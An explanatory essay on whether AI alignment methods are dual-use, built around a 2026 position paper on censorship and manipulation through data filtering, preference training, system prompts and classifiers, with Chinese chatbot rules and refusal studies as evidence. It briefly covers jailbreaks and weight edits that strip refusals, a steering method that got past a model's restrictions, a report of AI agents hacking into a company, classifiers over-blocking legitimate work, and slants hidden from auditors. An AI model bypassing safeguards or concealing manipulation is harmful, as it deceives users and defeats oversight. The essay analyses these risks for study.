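# Is AI Alignment Research Dual-Use, and Should It Pause?

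## What does it mean to call alignment research dual-use?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems follow the intentions or values of whoever sets their objectives, and how to check whether they do. Its best-known products are the techniques that turn a raw text predictor into a chatbot that answers politely and won't explain how to build a bomb. A technology is dual-use if it serves both beneficial and harmful purposes. The standard example is nuclear physics, which is used in both power stations and warheads. Alignment research is dual-use because the training that stops a chatbot from discussing explosives can also stop it from discussing a massacre or an opposition party.

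Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, warn that governments and companies can use alignment methods for censorship and manipulation, and that some already have. They oppose halting the research, though some people conclude that it should stop.

### How developers shape a language model

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on language models. A language model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength, or weight. Nobody writes its behaviour line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that during training the network works through enormous amounts of data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. For a language model, the output is a guess at the next word or piece of a word. Most current systems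 use a design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of the input that matter most for its meaning. The trained model is a huge collection of numbers, and even its developers understand its inner workings poorly. A company that wants the model to stop giving some kind of answer therefore has to steer it from outside, because there is no single line of code to find and delete.

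Developers can shape a model's behaviour at three stages. The first is pre-training, which gives the model its general knowledge. Developers choose the text it learns from, removing duplicates, personal data, pornography and junk. The second is post-training, which turns the model into an assistant. In preference training, human or AI judges compare answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In guideline-based training, the developer writes a set of principles and trains the model to follow them. The third stage is run time, when people are using the model. Controls at this stage include system prompts, which are instructions that the operator places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight, and safety classifiers, which are separate models that flag or block inputs or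 outputs.

The methods in this sequence that change a model more deeply also cost more. Changing the pre-training text means training the model again from scratch, which only very well-funded organisations can do, but it changes what the model knows. Rewriting a system prompt costs almost nothing and doesn't change the model's knowledge. Users see none of these changes. *The other side of AI safety* (2026), LMU Munich's account of work by two of its researchers, quotes Hackemann's point that a refusal doesn't necessarily mean the system lacks the knowledge, because someone may have deliberately trained it to withhold the answer.

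Researchers define alignment differently, and the dual-use question makes sense only under some of their definitions. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2021) defines an aligned system as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. By that definition, a chatbot that hides a massacre isn't aligned, because it isn't honest, and no censor could have any use for a well-aligned model. Ball and Hackemann start from a definition by Ji and others, which says alignment means making systems behave in line with "human intentions and values" but doesn't specify whose.

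The neutral definition describes the engineering better, because developers use the same procedure, with different examples, to train a model to refuse bomb recipes or history questions. A censor's chatbot that works as ordered is therefore aligned in the neutral sense. It is a case of deliberate misuse, the intentional use of a working method for a harmful end. Misalignment, by contrast, is behaviour that the developers and operators did not intend.

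### Two senses of "dual-use"

"Dual-use" usually describes a finished tool that people can use today for good or harm, such as a centrifuge or a classifier that blocks text on a given subject. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early survey of how attackers might exploit AI, applies the term to the whole field. It describes AI as dual-use in the way that human intelligence is, since some tasks that need intelligence are benign and others aren't. It also says that basic AI research, including research that increases people's control over AI, seems inherently dual-use.

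People who worry about very advanced AI often use "dual-use" in a different sense. They picture research as the technology tree in a strategy game, where each discovery unlocks later ones. A piece of knowledge is dual-use in this sense if it is an important prerequisite both for later technologies that anyone would want and for later technologies that would be disastrous, even if nobody misuses the knowledge itself. Suppose a team studies how to keep a model's behavior stable on unusual inputs because its plan for safe AI depends on that. Another team, which may also mean well, uses the result to build a more capable system without the rest of the safety plan.

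The prerequisite sense is much harder to apply than the tool sense. Whether a discovery does harm in this way depends on who else is working, what they are trying to achieve, and how soon they would have found the same thing without help. The last factor is the marginal effect of the research, the difference it makes compared with what would have happened anyway. As a shortcut, people sometimes call any work dual-use if it advances both alignment and capabilities (what a system is able to do, whatever its inclinations). But a method that adds a little to both today can bring either a good or a bad outcome closer.

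Preference training is dual-use as a tool, because it pushes a model towards whatever answers the judges reward, and as a prerequisite, because it made language models far more useful and so more worth building. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) tested models of different sizes before and after the training. The small models got worse at standard language tasks, but those with 13 billion and 52 billion weights did better when given no worked examples and no worse when given some. The Anthropic team concluded that behaving in an aligned fashion is "just another capability" and that there was little reason to deploy a model without it.

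People who fear censorship and people who fear a race to build powerful AI can both call RLHF dual-use while agreeing on almost nothing else. The first group worries that someone, such as a government official, will use RLHF to make models avoid forbidden topics. The second worries that RLHF will speed up the race by making models that customers want to buy, which can happen without anyone misusing it.

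### Warnings from 2021 and 2022

The people who developed the methods were already aware of these problems. In their 2021 paper, Askell and colleagues write that progress in aligning AI with human values does "not depend on any specific choice for these values", and that efficient techniques could serve misinformation, censorship or oppression. They could imagine people using even the words "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" for Orwellian ends. They also raise the prerequisite problem, that their comparisons of how training methods scale might help others improve capabilities with no regard for safety, and they worried that progress on alignment might become an excuse for carelessness.

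In their 2022 RLHF paper, Bai and colleagues call the effectiveness of preference training striking and concern about its use for censorship, fraud and misinformation legitimate. They write that if you can optimise for harmlessness, you can "flip the sign" and get a harmful system.

To collect data on harm, they asked paid workers to provoke the model into bad behaviour and, at each turn, to pick the *more harmful* of two replies. Training then uses this ranking to push the model away from the replies the workers picked, and a developer who reversed one sign would push it towards them. Researchers had already introduced such a bug by accident in 2019, while tuning GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on human preferences. The training still worked, and produced a model that optimised for negative sentiment while writing natural language.

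Reversing the sign produces a nasty chatbot, though, rather than a censor. Building a censor requires fresh examples of which subjects to avoid and what position to take on the rest. This requires labour but no new science.

The same paper appears not to follow this thought through. Shortly before the sign-flipping remark, it urges researchers to publish their alignment data, and says that while language models themselves can do harm, "no such argument can be made" about the data. Yet a ranking of answers by harm is exactly the kind of data whose sign can be flipped. The paper is more convincing about who should choose the values. It objects that private companies are making those choices opaquely, under governance that gives power to financially interested parties, and suggests that an independent body with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could build the datasets instead.

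In December 2022, Anthropic researchers acknowledged the dual-use problem a third time. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced a form of guideline-based training in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles, and an AI judge replaces the human one on questions of harm. The researchers write that each step from prompting to RLHF to this method lowers the barrier to training models that behave as their creators intend, and so also makes it easier to train "pernicious systems". They add that reducing the need for human feedback lets developers deploy systems that few humans have watched closely. This would help a censor, because fewer annotators would see the instructions.

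### The censor's toolkit

These were brief passages at the back of long technical papers. A full paper on the dual-use problem reached a large audience in July 2026, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul. Sarah Ball, a doctoral researcher in social data science and AI at LMU Munich, and Phil Hackemann, a political scientist there, wrote it as a position paper, a format in which researchers argue for a view instead of reporting a new method or experiment. It won the conference's Outstanding Position Paper Award. According to Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*, the two chairs of the position-paper track each read all the nominated papers separately and ranked them almost identically. They praised the paper for challenging the comfortable assumption, "held by some of us", that the field is a force for good.

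The thesis is that alignment methods can serve any purpose, so whoever defines the "intentions and values" decides whether the finished system serves safety or oppression. Ball and Hackemann look at two harms, censorship and manipulation. Censorship makes particular information unavailable to users. In manipulation, the system distorts facts or slants its answers to somebody's advantage, often without the user noticing.

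The Munich paper opens by saying that the alignment community has always been confident of being on the right side of history. This is overstated, since Askell and colleagues reminded their readers in 2021 that the road to hell is paved with good intentions. The paper cites all three of the Anthropic papers for their methods but doesn't mention their warnings. It does add a systematic treatment, going through the methods stage by stage, matching each to a possible misuse and to reported cases, and identifying who is in a position to carry out that misuse.

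On Ball and Hackemann's account, two kinds of actor have the reach to misuse alignment research on a large scale. The first is states, which rarely build leading models themselves but can make laws that bind the companies that do. A government that already obliges companies to block "harmful content" can widen the definition, perhaps in the name of national security, and the companies will do the technical work. The second is model providers, the firms that train the large models everyone else builds on. They can do this directly because they choose the data, the judges and the guidelines. Ball and Hackemann largely set aside smaller players who adapt an existing model for their own ends, because they have fewer resources and less reach. Criminals who strip the safeguards out of a freely downloadable model are a separate problem because, unlike censors, they want the model to be less aligned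 with its developer's intentions.

Every form of alignment suppresses or alters some output, so the paper offers a test for identifying clear misuse. A use is clear misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, including the freedoms of expression and thought and access to information in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It is also clear misuse if it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of billions of users who can neither see nor contest the decisions.

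Nearly every state has formally committed itself to human rights, so a government cannot easily dismiss the human-rights condition as a foreign preference. The condition settles flagrant cases, such as a chatbot whose makers have trained it to deny a well-documented killing. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that it doesn't settle where free speech ends and punishable hate speech begins, because societies draw that line in different places and any assessment, including a scientific one, will reflect the assessor's background. If one country's law requires chatbots to refuse Holocaust denial and another's would treat that refusal as censorship, the condition doesn't resolve the conflict.

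The private-interest condition can be read broadly or narrowly. Almost every provider decides privately how its model should answer and expects to make money from the result, so a broad reading would cover a company that makes its assistant pleasant to keep customers coming back. A narrow reading might exclude even an owner who publicly announces that his chatbot will share his politics, since users could then see the slant, though they might be unable to do anything about it. The condition is meant to cover only what counts as misuse under the strictest definition. That favours the narrow reading, and leaves it disputed whether many ordinary corporate decisions are misuse.

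### Three aims under one name

People who argue about whether alignment research should continue are often talking about different research. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), another position paper from the same conference, observes that alignment is a relation in which one thing agrees with another, so anyone who uses the word should be able to name both things. The paper finds that researchers name quite different pairs, and it sorts the pairs into three aims.

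*Task reliability* is the aim of getting a system to do what its developers want, on behaviour they can measure. RLHF for chatbots is an example. *Social judiciousness* concerns the effects of deployed systems on society. A system fails this standard if it creates or worsens an undesirable social trend, even if it follows orders faithfully. *Takeover avoidance* concerns the danger that future systems more capable than people will pursue their own goals, hide this, and end up beyond human control. The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 in work on takeover avoidance, and academics and companies then applied it to the other two aims.

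A chatbot that flawlessly carried out a government's order to conceal a massacre would meet the standard of task reliability but fail that of social judiciousness. Jha and colleagues label this type of failure malicious use. The chatbot's obedience would hardly be evidence either way about takeover avoidance, because we can infer little from it about whether a far more capable successor would stay obedient.

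This explains much of the misunderstanding. Critics who call alignment research a censor's toolkit take methods from task reliability and judge them by social judiciousness. Defenders who reply that halting the research would be reckless often have AI takeover in mind, and Ball and Hackemann themselves cite takeover among their reasons for wanting the research to continue. Both sides can be right, since preference training may help censors and someone still needs to work out how to keep control of superhuman machines. Jha and colleagues add that part of the disagreement is about facts. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who put the other aims first presumably find one implausible.

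The aims share some techniques, so abandoning the censor's techniques would also mean abandoning some that serve other aims. Jha and colleagues' first example of a technique that several camps could support is filtering the training data, which is also the first item in Ball and Hackemann's account of how to build a censor.

Their discussion of sycophancy, the habit some chatbots have of agreeing with whatever the user believes, provides an even more awkward example. A developer who wants to protect a user sliding into a delusion can train the model to push back, by giving it better access to established facts or by reinforcing its tendency to decline. This may well help the user, but it also gives the developer a working method for overriding what users believe. Someone worried about concentrated power could object to the project for that reason.

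## How can each alignment method be used to censor or manipulate?

A company can use data filtering, preference training, guideline-based training, system prompts or safety classifiers to make its chatbot avoid a subject or take a side on it. Ball and Hackemann rate the methods at each stage of development by what they require and how deeply they change the model.

| | Filtering before training | Preference and guideline-based training | System prompts and classifiers |
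|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | the pre-training pipeline | the model's weights | the running system |
| Computing power | very high | moderate to high | negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | high | moderate to high | low to moderate |
| Ease of changing | moderate to difficult | moderate | easy |
| Depth of change | fundamental | persistent | superficial |

The ratings apply to an actor who starts with nothing. Large providers already own the pipeline and train new models regularly, so adding an extra filter to the next training run requires little beyond running the filter.

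### Filtering the training data

Developers filter text in two ways. Heuristic filters apply simple rules, such as a list of blocked websites or a count of "dirty words" on a page. Model-based filters use a classifier to judge each document. A rule can remove most pages that name a particular event, but it also removes unrelated pages that use the same words and misses pages that mention the event indirectly. A classifier can pick out something more abstract, such as a viewpoint. Building a classifier takes more skill, though Ball and Hackemann note that better language models are making it easier.

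A model trained on filtered data can't repeat the information that was removed, unless later training or the conversation supplies it. If a user asks about an event that was filtered out, the model may respond that it has no information about the event or give a made-up answer, and neither response looks like censorship.

Only the organisation that trains a model can filter its training data directly, but others can do so indirectly. Ball and Hackemann point out that anyone who removes or distorts text on the public internet changes the models of every developer who later collects training data there. A government that deletes web pages in its own language therefore affects foreign chatbots without having any access to them.

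A developer can also shape a model's attitudes by choosing which text to train it on. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) trained language models from scratch only on Polish text from before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", a model with 107 million weights continued with a newspaper column about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. One with 349 million weights wrote in the tone of a demographer, with invented statistics that contradicted each other. Its text put 700,000 foreign Jews in the province but, three lines away, gave the total number of Jews there as 82,000. Given a neutral opening about news from Warsaw, the same model wrote a birth notice.

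These are single samples, and the first prompt named the topic, so they can't show how often the prejudice comes up. But the researchers had selected the training text by date, without trying to make the models hostile, and the models learned the prejudice from it. A developer who trained a model on a ruling party's newspapers would presumably give it the party's opinions in the same way.

### Preference training

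In preference training, the developer first uses the judges' comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which predicts their choices. It gives every answer a score, written r. The gap between two scores fixes the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(r(B)-r(A)\big)}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and the further A's score rises above B's, the closer the probability gets to 100%.

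The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting away from its original behaviour. A number called β sets the size of the penalty. If the training works perfectly, the new probability of an answer y is its original probability times a factor that depends on its score, rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 100%:

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \;\propto\; p_{\text{original}}(y) \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

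A large β keeps the model close to the original, and a small β lets the scores dominate.

In an invented example, a model refuses a historical question 5% of the time, so the odds of a refusal are 1 to 19. The developer recruits judges who prefer the refusal in 95% of comparisons. By the first formula, the reward gap is ln 19, or about 2.94. With β at 1, the second formula multiplies the odds of a refusal by 19, which makes them even, so the model refuses half the time. With β at 0.5, it multiplies the odds by 19 twice, and refusals rise to 95%.

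If someone reverses the labels, so that the judges are recorded as preferring the answer in 95% of comparisons, the reward gap has the same size but the opposite sign.

| β | Refusals if judges favour refusing | Refusals if judges favour answering |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 0.01% |

The score r is whatever number best predicts what the judges chose, and neither formula has a term for goodness or truth.

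A censor therefore has to control the judges. Ball and Hackemann describe how a provider could do this by selecting annotators who already agree with it, briefing them carefully, and curating the comparisons to favour its own ideology. For the training that follows, the provider also needs the model's weights and enough computing power, though much less than pre-training takes.

The second formula also explains why a trained refusal is incomplete. Multiplying a positive probability by a positive factor never gives zero, so at β = 0.5 the model still answers 5% of the time. If attempts were independent, a user who asked twenty times would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. That figure is only illustrative, because real training only approximates the formula and real chatbots often repeat themselves. Still, the answer remains in the model, and a jailbreak (a prompt written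 to get round its restrictions) can bring it out.

### Guideline-based training

The formulas still apply to Constitutional AI, except that the score r reflects an AI judge's reading of the written principles. OpenAI's deliberative alignment instead teaches the model a set of policies and trains it to reason about them before it answers. The developer doesn't need people to write sample reasoning or rank answers for safety.

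Guidelines would save a censor a lot of time. To forbid a new subject, the censor would add a sentence and train the model again, whereas preference training would require new comparisons and a new reward model. Ball and Hackemann say in their text that guidelines are more flexible, but their table hides the difference by putting both methods in one column. Access and durability are much the same for both, since the developer changes the weights either way.

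A written rule also covers cases its writer never listed. A ban on content that "damages national unity" might apply to a poem or a map, and the AI judge decides which ones. This saves labour, but the censor gives up some control, and the trained model may start refusing harmless questions about regional cooking. Written rules are probably also easier to leak than a bias spread across thousands of comparisons, since no single annotator sees most of them.

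### System prompts

A system prompt affects the model's answers the same way any other context does. The provider can write one, and so can a business that builds a product on the provider's model. The writer needs no special training, and the instruction takes effect immediately.

An instruction in the prompt also stops working as soon as somebody deletes it. Ball and Hackemann observe that this superficiality lets a malicious actor adapt to scrutiny. An operator can remove an instruction when journalists start asking questions and put it back a month later, so an auditor who tests the chatbot in March can't be sure how it will behave in April. While it is in place, a single line may affect every conversation for a user who can neither read nor edit the prompt.

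System prompts are less precise. The model applies a short instruction to subjects its author never had in mind, which can embarrass the author, as apparently happened with Elon Musk's chatbot Grok.

The table omits a newer technique that steers a model's output by manipulating specific concepts inside the model. Mikhail Belkin of the University of California San Diego and Adit Radhakrishnan of MIT led the team that published it in *Science* in February 2026. According to UC San Diego (2026), it needs much less computing power than existing methods. In one test, the team overcame a model's restrictions and got it to give instructions for using street drugs. The same kind of control could presumably strengthen or weaken a political idea. Like post-training, the technique requires access to the model's internals, but the computing power it needs is closer to that of run-time control.

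### Safety classifiers

A developer builds a classifier by training it on labelled examples of what to block. This takes some expertise and computing power, though less now that ready-made models are available. The provider can adjust the classifier or switch it off without retraining the chatbot.

Classifiers suit censorship better than manipulation, because they can block an answer but can't rewrite it. They also make mistakes that people notice. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, tried to use Claude models to investigate after OpenAI's agents hacked into it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the models' guardrails misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, and the company turned to models without those guardrails.

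Safety researchers and censors would both like fewer mistakes of this kind. A crude filter that blocks every mention of Tiananmen Square will annoy tourists asking for directions and draw attention to the ban. An accurate one blocks questions about what happened there in 1989 and lets the tourists' questions through. Ball and Hackemann argue that every improvement in a classifier's accuracy also helps censorship.

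### Removing knowledge and training a refusal

The difference between a model that lacks knowledge and one that withholds it is clearest when a developer publishes the weights. A user who runs a private copy can leave out the system prompt and the classifier. Refusal training is part of the weights, but users can remove much of it too, by a process that CBS News calls "model abliteration". Removing these restrictions doesn't give the model knowledge it never acquired.

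"Persistent" is therefore a fair rating for post-training in a closed model, because users can't change its weights, but it is too strong for an open one. Ball and Hackemann partly concede this in their text, writing that further training can undo such changes.

Using filtering to withhold different topics from different people has required training a separate model from scratch for each combination of topics. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026), from the firm AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, introduces a method that avoids this, called Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM). GRAM is meant to let a vetted biosecurity laboratory use a model with advanced virology knowledge while everyone else gets the same model without it.

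GRAM adds small groups of extra neurons, called modules, to every layer of the network, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on ordinary text, its general weights learn in the usual way. When it trains on a virology paper, it uses both the general weights and the virology module to predict the next word. The module always updates, but the general weights update only some of the time, about half in the main experiment, so knowledge of virology collects in the module. The developer can later remove most of that knowledge by switching the module off.

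To measure the effect, Roland and colleagues compare each model with an ordinary one trained on everything. A score of 1 means the model predicts a type of text as well as the ordinary model does. A score of 0.6 means it predicts that text only as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training.

The first test used two million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. With the relevant module on, the model scored 0.99 on stories about alien encounters. With the deadlines module off, it scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines, compared with 0.65 for a model never trained on them. Scores don't fall to zero because much of predicting a story about deadlines depends on knowing English.

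The researchers picked the four topics in alphabetical order. The method removed stories about deadlines, which nobody considers dangerous, and it would presumably also work on the history of a protest movement if someone supplied the labels.

In a more realistic test, the team trained models with 800 million weights on web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching a module off worked about as well as filtering. The team then simulated an attack by retraining each model on a small sample of the missing material, about half a million words and word pieces. GRAM and filtering both held up well, but retraining brought back most of the knowledge that a rival technique had tried to erase from a finished model. With much more data or computing power, an attacker would probably recover some knowledge even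 from a filtered model.

GRAM coped better than filtering when the labels were incomplete. This matters because labelling is expensive at scale, and a small amount of mislabelled text may be enough to teach a large model something dangerous (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Data Filtering*). When Roland and colleagues withheld half the labels, a filtered model still scored 0.85 on the forbidden subjects, while a model trained with GRAM scored 0.60. They attribute this to the way a module, once it has started to specialise, also absorbs what the model learns from similar unlabelled text.

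An earlier experiment found something similar. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) steered the learning from just 20 virology-related words and word pieces into a removable part of a model with 700 million weights. After they deleted that part, the model got worse at predicting text related to bioweapons, even when they excluded those 20 items from the measurement. This would help a safety team, since nobody can label the whole internet, but it would also help a censor with an incomplete list of banned terms.

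These results undermine the table's assumption that deep changes are hard to alter. One GRAM training run with four modules gives sixteen possible combinations of knowledge, and the provider can switch between them without retraining. In one country, a company could in principle serve a version of its chatbot that lacks knowledge of a historical event, while serving the complete version in a neighboring country. It would have to choose the event before training, though, because only topics with their own module can be switched off this way. The table's rating of "moderate to difficult" still holds for other topics.

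GRAM is a long way from such uses. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company hasn't applied the method to any Claude model and may never do so. The largest model in the experiments had 5 billion weights, far fewer than a leading commercial system. Nobody yet knows whether later preference training would erode the separation. Some knowledge may also be too entangled with everything else to remove cleanly. Political history looks like a hard case, because an important event also comes up in biographies, novels and legal disputes.

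Another doubt is that models capable of learning continually could work out missing knowledge for themselves, a possibility raised in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*. This seems more plausible for science than for history. A capable model might reconstruct some virology from general biology, but it can't deduce how many people died in a particular square on a particular night and would have to read that somewhere. Removal might therefore serve a censor of history better than a biosecurity team, at least while the chatbot has no access to outside sources.

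The GRAM experiments removed subjects, which is a different task from removing an attitude toward a subject. A filter that deleted every mention of Jews from the old Polish texts would remove the prejudice along with everything else written there about Jews. To remove only the antisemitism, a developer would have to separate hostile writing about Jews from all other writing about them.

Recent work suggests that developers can sometimes isolate a behavior after pre-training. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) includes tests of GRAFT, a method by Ward and others that adds two sets of extra weights to each layer, one to keep and one to delete. In one set of tests, the unwanted trait was giving dangerous advice. After the researchers deleted the second set of weights, none of the prompts they tried restored the trait. Even with the most effective prompts found by an automated search, at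 most 2.5% of the answers were believable dangerous advice.

The method failed in 3 of 17 combinations of model and task, and in one of those failures the model wrote nonsense after the deletion. Where it works, it is much harder to bypass than an ordinary refusal, at a stage where Ball and Hackemann expected jailbreaks to succeed.

### Why manipulation is harder to notice than refusal

Someone who asks about a massacre and gets "I can't discuss that" at least learns that there is something to look up, and can try another chatbot or a library. A slanted answer gives no such hint, because it reads as well as any other and may contain only true sentences, with the important ones left out. Users would notice the omission only if they already knew the subject, and people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know.

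A provider could use preference training to slant a model's answers without asking anyone to lie. Suppose that a model describes a disputed law in two accurate ways, one sympathetic and one critical, and uses each half the time. The judges like the sympathetic version slightly better and choose it in 60% of comparisons. By the earlier formula, training raises that version's share to 69% with β at 0.5, and to 98% with β at 0.1. In the second case, users almost always see the version that the judges only mildly preferred, though each answer is still reasonable. An outsider could detect the change only by asking the same question many times and counting how often each version appears, preferably with records from before the training for comparison.

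Companies can also change a service without telling the affected user. In June 2026, Anthropic drew criticism for quietly downgrading certain requests to its Fable 5 model, and then changed course (Fortune, 2026). The downgrade was a safety measure and was not meant to change anyone's opinions. But a user who gets a worse answer has much less reason to suspect interference than one who gets a refusal.

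Even an inspector with access to the training data might miss a slant. The newsletter Import AI (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a "teacher" model a trait and had it respond to unrelated prompts. They removed badly formatted responses and, in some cases, used another model to remove anything that seemed connected with the trait. A "student" model trained on the remaining responses still picked up the trait. This happened only when both models started from the same base model, so an outsider's data would rarely have the effect. But a company that trains its next chatbot on text from another model with the same base would meet that condition, and reading the text might not reveal the trait.

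## What evidence is there that alignment methods are already used this way?

China is the best-documented case, because its government has published rules on what chatbots may produce and researchers have tested how Chinese models behave. The rules are direct evidence of what officials want, and the tests show what the models do, but rarely why they do it. The evidence outside China is thinner, and the main cases are Elon Musk's chatbot Grok and political pressure on AI companies in the United States.

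### What the Chinese rules require

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and several ministries issued the Interim Measures for generative AI in July 2023, and they took effect that August. Article 4 requires providers to "adhere to the core socialist values" and forbids them from inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system (English text in Sidley's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). Ball and Hackemann add that the ban extends to content that harms the nation's image.

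The Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Another translation, Emerging Technology Observatory's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, includes an exemption for companies and universities that develop a model without offering it to the public there. A Chinese laboratory can therefore build a model that discusses any topic, as long as it doesn't offer the model to the mainland public.

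Article 4 sets aims and leaves the engineering to the companies. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024) quotes a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report on how officials checked the results. According to unnamed people familiar with the matter, companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers were safe. They also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline to answer, roughly half of them about political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A reader of the blog added test questions from Fudan University that had appeared in the Financial Times, including one that asked for five attention-grabbing Twitter topics about cooperation between the US and Taiwan.

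Ball and Hackemann treat the refusal sets as evidence that the state steers post-training. The sets show which refusals the regulator wants, but they don't show how a company produces them, because a company could pass the test by putting a classifier in front of an unchanged model.

A published national standard has applied since 1 November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, lists DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security among the organisations that drafted it. The standard's numbers are much smaller than those in the newspaper report.

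| | Reported in July 2024 | Standard in force since November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions testing whether answers are safe | 20,000 to 70,000 | at least 2,000 |
| Questions the model must refuse | 5,000 to 10,000 | at least 500 |
| Questions the model must not refuse | none reported | at least 500 |
| Pass mark for safe answers | none reported | 90% |
| Pass marks for refusals | none reported | at least 95% of the first group, at most 5% of the second |

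In an assessment, testers draw at least 300 questions from each of the two refusal banks. If they draw exactly 300 from each, a model passes when it refuses at least 285 of the forbidden questions and no more than 15 of the permitted ones.

The 2024 figures are therefore not today's published requirement, but officials may still ask for them in practice, since the standard only sets minimums. *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), a catalogue entry for the standard, classes it as recommended. The CSET translation comes with a warning that officials may struggle to enforce the stricter parts on companies that compete fiercely and release models quickly. Still, the Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 (carried by Magzter) that chatbots must pass an ideological test before release.

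Much of the standard would be familiar to a safety team in California, since its 31 risks include terrorism, pornography, sex discrimination and breaches of privacy. Only three are plainly about protecting the political order: subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and threats to national unity and social stability. The refusal bank must contain at least 20 questions on each of 17 risks, so a company could meet that minimum with 60 questions on the three political risks. That is far below the "roughly half" reported in 2024.

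The standard also covers every stage at which a developer can shape a model. Before collecting text from a source, the provider checks a sample and must reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It then filters all the remaining training data. The provider also keeps a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated every week. The people who label safety data must pass an assessment that includes knowledge of the relevant laws, and a reviewer must approve every label. Once the service is running, the provider screens what users type and suspends those who repeatedly enter forbidden material.

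The test includes questions that a model must *not* refuse, about China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs". A provider would fail if its chatbot declined everything sensitive. The chatbot has to discuss the political system without harming the national image. Together, these requirements reward a company for replacing a visible refusal with an acceptable answer, which moves it from censorship towards manipulation. The drafters may simply have wanted useful chatbots, since needless refusals annoy users. A company also needs an accurate safety classifier to pass the test.

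Some Chinese officials worry that too much regulation would hold back the country's AI industry, according to Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025). The same article reports that the authorities had taken down nearly a million pieces of AI-generated content in three months.

### How Chinese models behave

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, compared four Chinese models (DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen) with four American ones (Claude, Gemini and two versions of GPT). A model that refuses many political requests may just be cautious about everything. To allow for this, the researchers matched 58 harmful political requests with 58 non-political ones of similar severity, and calculated how much further the refusal rate rose for politics in the Chinese group:

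$$(\text{China}_{\text{political}}-\text{China}_{\text{other}})-(\text{US}_{\text{political}}-\text{US}_{\text{other}})=18.4 \text{ percentage points}$$

This gap could easily be chance, despite its size. There are 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, and if nationality made no difference, the real division should look like any other. The researchers tried all 70, and 17 of them, about a quarter, gave a gap at least as large as the real one, hence the p-value of 0.243. To reach the usual 5% threshold, the real gap would have had to be among the three largest. Testing more prompts would not have solved this problem, because the study had too few models. When the researchers left out the two most permissive American models, the gap fell to −0.9 points.

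Another difficulty is that the requests were for help with things like rigging elections, staging a coup and censoring the press. A model that refuses to plan a coup isn't depriving anybody of information, so even a solid result would have been poor evidence of censorship.

The second experiment by Liu and colleagues addresses the question much more directly. They wrote 216 requests from an ordinary citizen about lawful, peaceful political activity, on 18 topics such as the minimum wage and online speech. Each request had three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. For a minimum-wage request, one version was set in Guangzhou and Wuhan, another in Lyon and Marseille, and the third in the invented towns of Riverton and Oakvale.

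| Share of requests refused | China | Foreign democracy | Fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four US models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi supplied a plan when the researchers asked for help with a petition in a Canadian city, but when they changed the names to Chinese cities, it declined and pointed them to official channels. General caution can't explain the difference, because each model is compared with itself.

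The requests also differed in whether the citizen wanted to organise other people or to research and write alone, and in whether the citizen supported or opposed the government. These differences mattered because the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts had earlier found that Chinese social media censors often tolerate harsh criticism of the government but remove posts that could lead to collective action.

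The Chinese models' refusals followed a similar pattern. They refused 32.6% of requests for help with writing or researching alone and 59.7% of requests for help with organising others. They refused 53.7% even when the citizen wanted to organise support for the government. The gap between organising and working alone was much smaller, at 8 percentage points, for non-political events such as a charity book drive for a library.

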